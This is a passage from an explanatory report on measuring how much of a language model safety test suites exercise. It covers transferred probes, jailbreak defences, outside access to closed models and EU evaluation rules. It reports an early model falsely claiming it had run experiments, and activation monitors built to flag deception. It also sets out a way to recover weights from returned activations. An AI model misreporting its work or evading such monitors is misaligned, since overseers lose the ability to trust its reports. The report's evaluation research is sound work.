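With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's size. The researchers trained a probe on these numbers from one model, then applied it to another without retraining it. The second model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label any of its replies.

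For trivia and safety, the team used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with each in turn as the target. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard would label a reply unsafe. For mathematics, the team used a separate group of four models, and the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens whether a solution would be correct. The team then tried models outside each group. In the table, a score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The "same model" column shows probes trained on the target itself, and the other columns show transferred probes.

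| What the probe predicts | Same model | Within the group | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, trivia | 93.7 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 57.5 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 81.8 | 78.0 | – | – | 52.4 |

Within the groups, transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over guessing for each type of task. Outside the groups, trivia probes worked as well as before, but safety probes got worse on Gemma and GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' replies were unsafe, or about two to ten replies in a test set of 200 prompts.

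The failure on mathematics is clearer. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 78.5, so its hidden states contained the information, but the rule learned from the other models didn't fit them. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test. Bakker and Louizos say routing may have contributed, but that they can't separate its effect from those of other differences in design and training.

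Transfer also failed on some weak models. On one set of trivia questions, every probe trained on another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model did well. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8 on one with 70 billion, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model. A probe trained on the larger model scored near chance on the smaller one. The small-to-large result is encouraging for researchers who can only run small models, but it comes from one pair of models in one family. The study didn't include Llama 2 or Vicuna.

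*SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak defences, found that GradientCuff, which relies on the protected model's own internals, worked well against one multi-turn attack on Llama 3 but not on Vicuna-13b-v1.5. GuardReasoner, a defence that runs as a separate model, worked well on both. The review attributes GradientCuff's poorer result on Vicuna to that model's weaker safety training. If so, an internal measurement developed on a model with little safety training may behave differently on one with a lot, even when the two have similar designs.

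### What a fair replication would need

Kimi K3 would be an expensive and poor place to start. It differs from Llama 2 in size, routing, reasoning and training, so nobody could tell which difference had changed the result. It would be better to change one thing at a time. Llama-3.1-8B is a close successor to Llama-2-7b-chat because it is dense and doesn't write out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, so the two have the same architecture, much like Llama 2 and Vicuna. GPT-OSS-20B would then add a mixture of experts, and it needs only about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Running Llama-2-7b-chat with the same code would show whether the team can reproduce the old result.

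The prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the models. A test of newer models would also need the comparison still missing for Llama 2, between successful and refused attacks in the same template, with sets of equal size. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research on ordinary software which found that coverage isn't strongly correlated with how well a test suite finds faults once the number of tests is held constant. Collecting enough failures could take the most work. At the rates Bakker and Louizos saw, getting 100 unsafe replies would take about 2,000 to 10,000 plain prompts, so the team would probably need strong attacks.

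For reasoning models, the team should record activations at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning and at the start of the answer, and report each separately. It should run every prompt several times, since a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on another. For mixture-of-experts models, it should report the share of experts reached separately from the share of neurons covered inside those experts. It should choose its rule for setting thresholds before seeing the results, and could use a percentage rule like the one Wei and colleagues proposed.

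A replication should include several models of each type and, where possible, more than one training run of the same model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested three small open-weight models on 50 prompts and acknowledges that this can't establish how its findings generalise to deployed systems. It also didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary between runs. Even two models with the same training can have different weaknesses, as the title of another paper states, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

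## Can coverage be measured on models whose weights are closed?

The developer of a closed model can measure coverage on it, and outsiders can too if the developer shares the activations or runs the calculation for them. Without that help, a tester can measure how varied the prompts are, or measure coverage on an open-weight model and hope the result carries over. Both substitutes are easy to calculate, but neither measures how much of the closed model a test suite exercises.

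### Developers already read activations

The developer of a closed model can record its activations whenever it runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests before release, describes a tool that turns the activation at a given token into a short description in words. An AI investigator compares these descriptions with the transcript to find places where they differ. In one coding conversation, an early version of the model wrote that its new strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, although it could not run code. The tool's description of the activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

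Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The tool can help explain a failure that a test has found, but coverage is meant to show what the tests have missed.

An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, came closer. Anthropic monitored activations at scale in reinforcement learning transcripts. *Section 4b*, unofficial notes on that card, describes a pipeline that used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the 99th percentile. Anthropic would only need to count the features that a test suite pushes past that threshold to get a coverage score.

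The September card's table of contents lists no such score. The card uses the word "coverage" in other senses. "Cyber harm coverage" refers to the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the safety classifiers flag. Elsewhere, "coverage" refers to the range of situations in an automated audit, which draws on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Anthropic writes that full coverage is impossible in the audit and lists seven blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, and languages other than English. An AI model that reviewed the draft identified gaps that the company knew of but had left off the list, such as thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterise behaviours that rare. An activation-based score might reveal gaps that nobody had thought of, as Bohacek and colleagues found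 for benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

Even then, the score would apply to only part of the product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the same prompts would produce the same coverage on both. But Fable has extra classifiers, which can block a request or pass the conversation to a less capable model. The developer would have to measure that model's activations separately.

Outsiders also couldn't check a published score by querying the model, because two models can give identical replies and have different neuron coverage, as the doubling edit to Llama 2 showed. A developer could also choose a threshold low enough to bring NC close to 100%. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She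 proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them, and a coverage threshold would belong in it.

### Secure access for outside testers

Casper and colleagues, who argue for white-box audits, also describe how a developer could allow them without the weights leaving its servers. The simplest way is to bring the auditors to the developer's premises and give them full access in a secure room. They could then calculate any coverage criterion and look at the activations when a score seemed odd. This is expensive, but other industries do it. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

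Another option is a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a calculation from the rest of the computer and can prove which program is running. The tester would supply a coverage program and a secret test suite, the developer would supply the weights, and the enclave would release only the agreed result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

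A developer could instead build a research interface that runs the tester's requests on the real model and returns the results. The developer's most important choice is how much to return. The table gives figures for the 262,144 neurons of Llama-2-7b-chat, using 1,500 prompts and activations from the last token only.

| What the interface returns | Data for the whole suite | What the tester can calculate |
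|---|---|---|
| every activation | 786 megabytes | any criterion, at any threshold |
| one yes-or-no entry per neuron and prompt | 49 megabytes | NC at one threshold, for any part of the suite |
| number of active neurons in each block's attention layer, per prompt | 96 kilobytes | how strongly each prompt activates each block |
| one NC score | 3 bytes | which of two suites covers more, at one threshold |

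A developer has good reason to hesitate over the first row. Suppose that a layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, and that the interface returns both x and the result y = Wx. The tester collects many inputs as the columns of a matrix X, collects the results as the columns of Y, and calculates

W = YX⁻¹.

If x has 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 independent inputs are enough. A single prompt that fills Llama 2's context could supply them if activations are available for every token. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the model, though they think a small sample of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal the length of the hidden states.

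A single score reveals almost nothing about the weights, but the tester can't tell from it whether coverage was already near its maximum. Scores at several thresholds would help. The counts in the third row would help too, since Zhou and colleagues' detector recognised most jailbreak attempts on Llama 2 from only those 32 numbers per prompt.

Testers could also debug their programs before running them on the real model. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and then submit them. Llama 2 could partly serve as the mock model for coverage tests, if the program sets thresholds by a rule instead of using fixed numbers.

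In practice, Charnock and colleagues report, developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's September card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards with over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts on the model. Even with this much testing, evaluators can't tell from replies alone how much of the model they exercised.

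### What European rules say about access

Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to their riskiest models. This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, token scores and the version with the fewest safety measures. The same terms apply to independent external evaluators. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than Apollo and the UK institute had.

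"As appropriate" is open to dispute, because under the code developers should also consider the security risks of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the term more precise: black-box (minimal information), grey-box (substantial information) and white-box (comprehensive information). Their grey-box level can include hidden activations, so it could be enough for NC and most other coverage criteria. They link this level to the code's phrase "the state of the art" and suggest it for models with significant jumps in capability. This is their interpretation, and the code doesn't define the levels.

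A developer can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. After release, developers again promise under the code to give independent evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures, but the code doesn't mention activations.

Two other provisions in the code would help someone measuring coverage. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluations without permission. Otherwise they could train on the prompts that testers must send to a closed model to get its activations. Developers must also tell the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, what access they gave evaluators. But the code's appendix on model evaluations doesn't require a coverage score. The glossary comes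 closest, mentioning the diversity of the test environment as one way to show that results apply outside the test.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts, and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

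Legal power doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for this purpose. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office's first formal step, on 24 August, was to request information from developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would make on-site measurement much easier.

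### Measuring the prompts instead

A tester with no access to activations can still measure the test suite. The easiest method is to count harm categories. If C is a list of categories and T is the suite, then

category coverage = |{c in C : at least one prompt in T belongs to c}| / |C|.

A coverage score depends on the list of topics used to calculate it. The EU code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Four prompts, one for each risk, would score 100%. Four prompts on different topics from SORRY-Bench's list of 44 would score only 9%. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, so a tester who wanted to cover every combination of area and language would have 112 to test.

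The formula also ignores how many prompts each category has. Suppose that a suite of 100 prompts has 91 about fraud and one about each of nine other harms. It covers all ten categories. A tester can detect the imbalance by calculating

effective number of categories = exp(−Σ_c p_c ln p_c),

where p_c is the share of prompts in category c. An even suite would score 10, and this one scores about 1.6.

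For prompts without labels, the tester can use an embedding model, a separate network that turns each text into a vector e(x) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. One measure of spread is the average of

1 − cos(e(x), e(y))

over all pairs of prompts x and y. Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the value is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Like NLC, this average can fall when the suite grows. Two prompts at right angles have a spread of 1, and adding an exact copy of one of them lowers it to 0.67. Counting clusters avoids the problem. The tester groups a large reference collection of prompts by their embeddings and calculates the share of groups that the suite reaches, much as RACC's cluster score does with hidden states.

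These measures share the main strength of neuron coverage, the ability to distinguish a varied suite from a repetitive one. But they describe only the prompts, so a suite would get the same score for Llama 2 and Vicuna, although Vicuna fulfils far more unsafe requests. The score also wouldn't change if the developer retrained the model. An embedding model might also place a harmful request and the same request with a short jailbreak suffix close together, even if the suffix determines whether the tested model refuses.

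A tester can make coverage depend on the model by counting the kinds of reply it gives. Guo and colleagues list output behaviour, along with inputs and internal states, among the things that coverage criteria can measure. With 44 topics and two outcomes, refusal and fulfilment, there are 88 combinations to cover. But a model that correctly refused every request could score at most 50%, even if the testing were thorough.

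Wei and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between category coverage and neuron-level coverage. When they went from two harm categories to all ten, category coverage rose from 20% to 100% by definition, while neuron-level coverage barely changed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found that, for image models, the diversity of image features was a more reliable guide to faults than neuron-level coverage. Embeddings might have the same advantage for prompts, but a result on images can't establish that.

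### Measuring an open-weight model in its place

A tester can also measure coverage on an open-weight model, improve the suite there, and then run it on the closed one. The two scores don't have to match. The method assumes only that test suites rank in the same order on both models:

if coverage_open(A) > coverage_open(B), then coverage_closed(A) > coverage_closed(B).

Coverage rankings of very different test suites may well carry over from open models to closed ones. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, neuron coverage (NC) in the attention layers ranked paraphrases, plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts in the same order on all four models. But an embedding model could probably rank such different suites correctly too. Measuring activations is worth the extra work only if it also gets finer distinctions right, and finer distinctions are less likely to carry over. Safety probes,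 for instance, lost much of their accuracy when Bakker and Louizos moved them to less similar models.

Cen and Alur suggest using related open models to get extra information for black-box audits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma might be a reasonable choice for testing a closed model from the same company, but models from the same developer may not share a design. A tester could check whether one model can stand in for another by treating an open-weight model as if it were closed and comparing how 20 suites rank on it and on a second open-weight model. It would be better still if the closed model's developer ran the same 20 suites and returned the scores, which would reveal very little about the weights.

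### Releasing weights or granting access

If developers released their weights, testers wouldn't need any of these arrangements, but people who want to misuse the model would gain the same freedom. Fine-tuning can remove safety training. The classifiers that distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloaded the weights would have a model without them. Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

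A developer also can't take back released weights. Under the EU code, developers are expected to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. A company can do that by shutting down an interface, but it can't delete copies on other people's computers. The code's duty to protect the weights ends once they are available for download. It also doesn't apply to a model if a more capable one is already downloadable, since an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker one. By the same reasoning, releasing a model becomes less dangerous as better ones become available, and few people would now worry about the weights of Llama 2.

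Secure access could give testers a dangerous model's activations without these risks. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level developers already accept. Employees may even be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know, because competing companies regularly recruit them.

But fewer people get secure access, and the developer helps choose them. The code requires it to publish its selection criteria for evaluators after release, and normally prevents it from delaying their findings by more than 30 business days. It is harder to protect evaluators' ability to repeat a measurement. Charnock and colleagues say independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it, which takes money and staff time from the developer. Kim and colleagues could challenge Yuan and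 colleagues' coverage criterion with their own experiments, without asking a developer's permission. Other testers could challenge a coverage score from a secure room that way only while the developer kept the model running and let them in.
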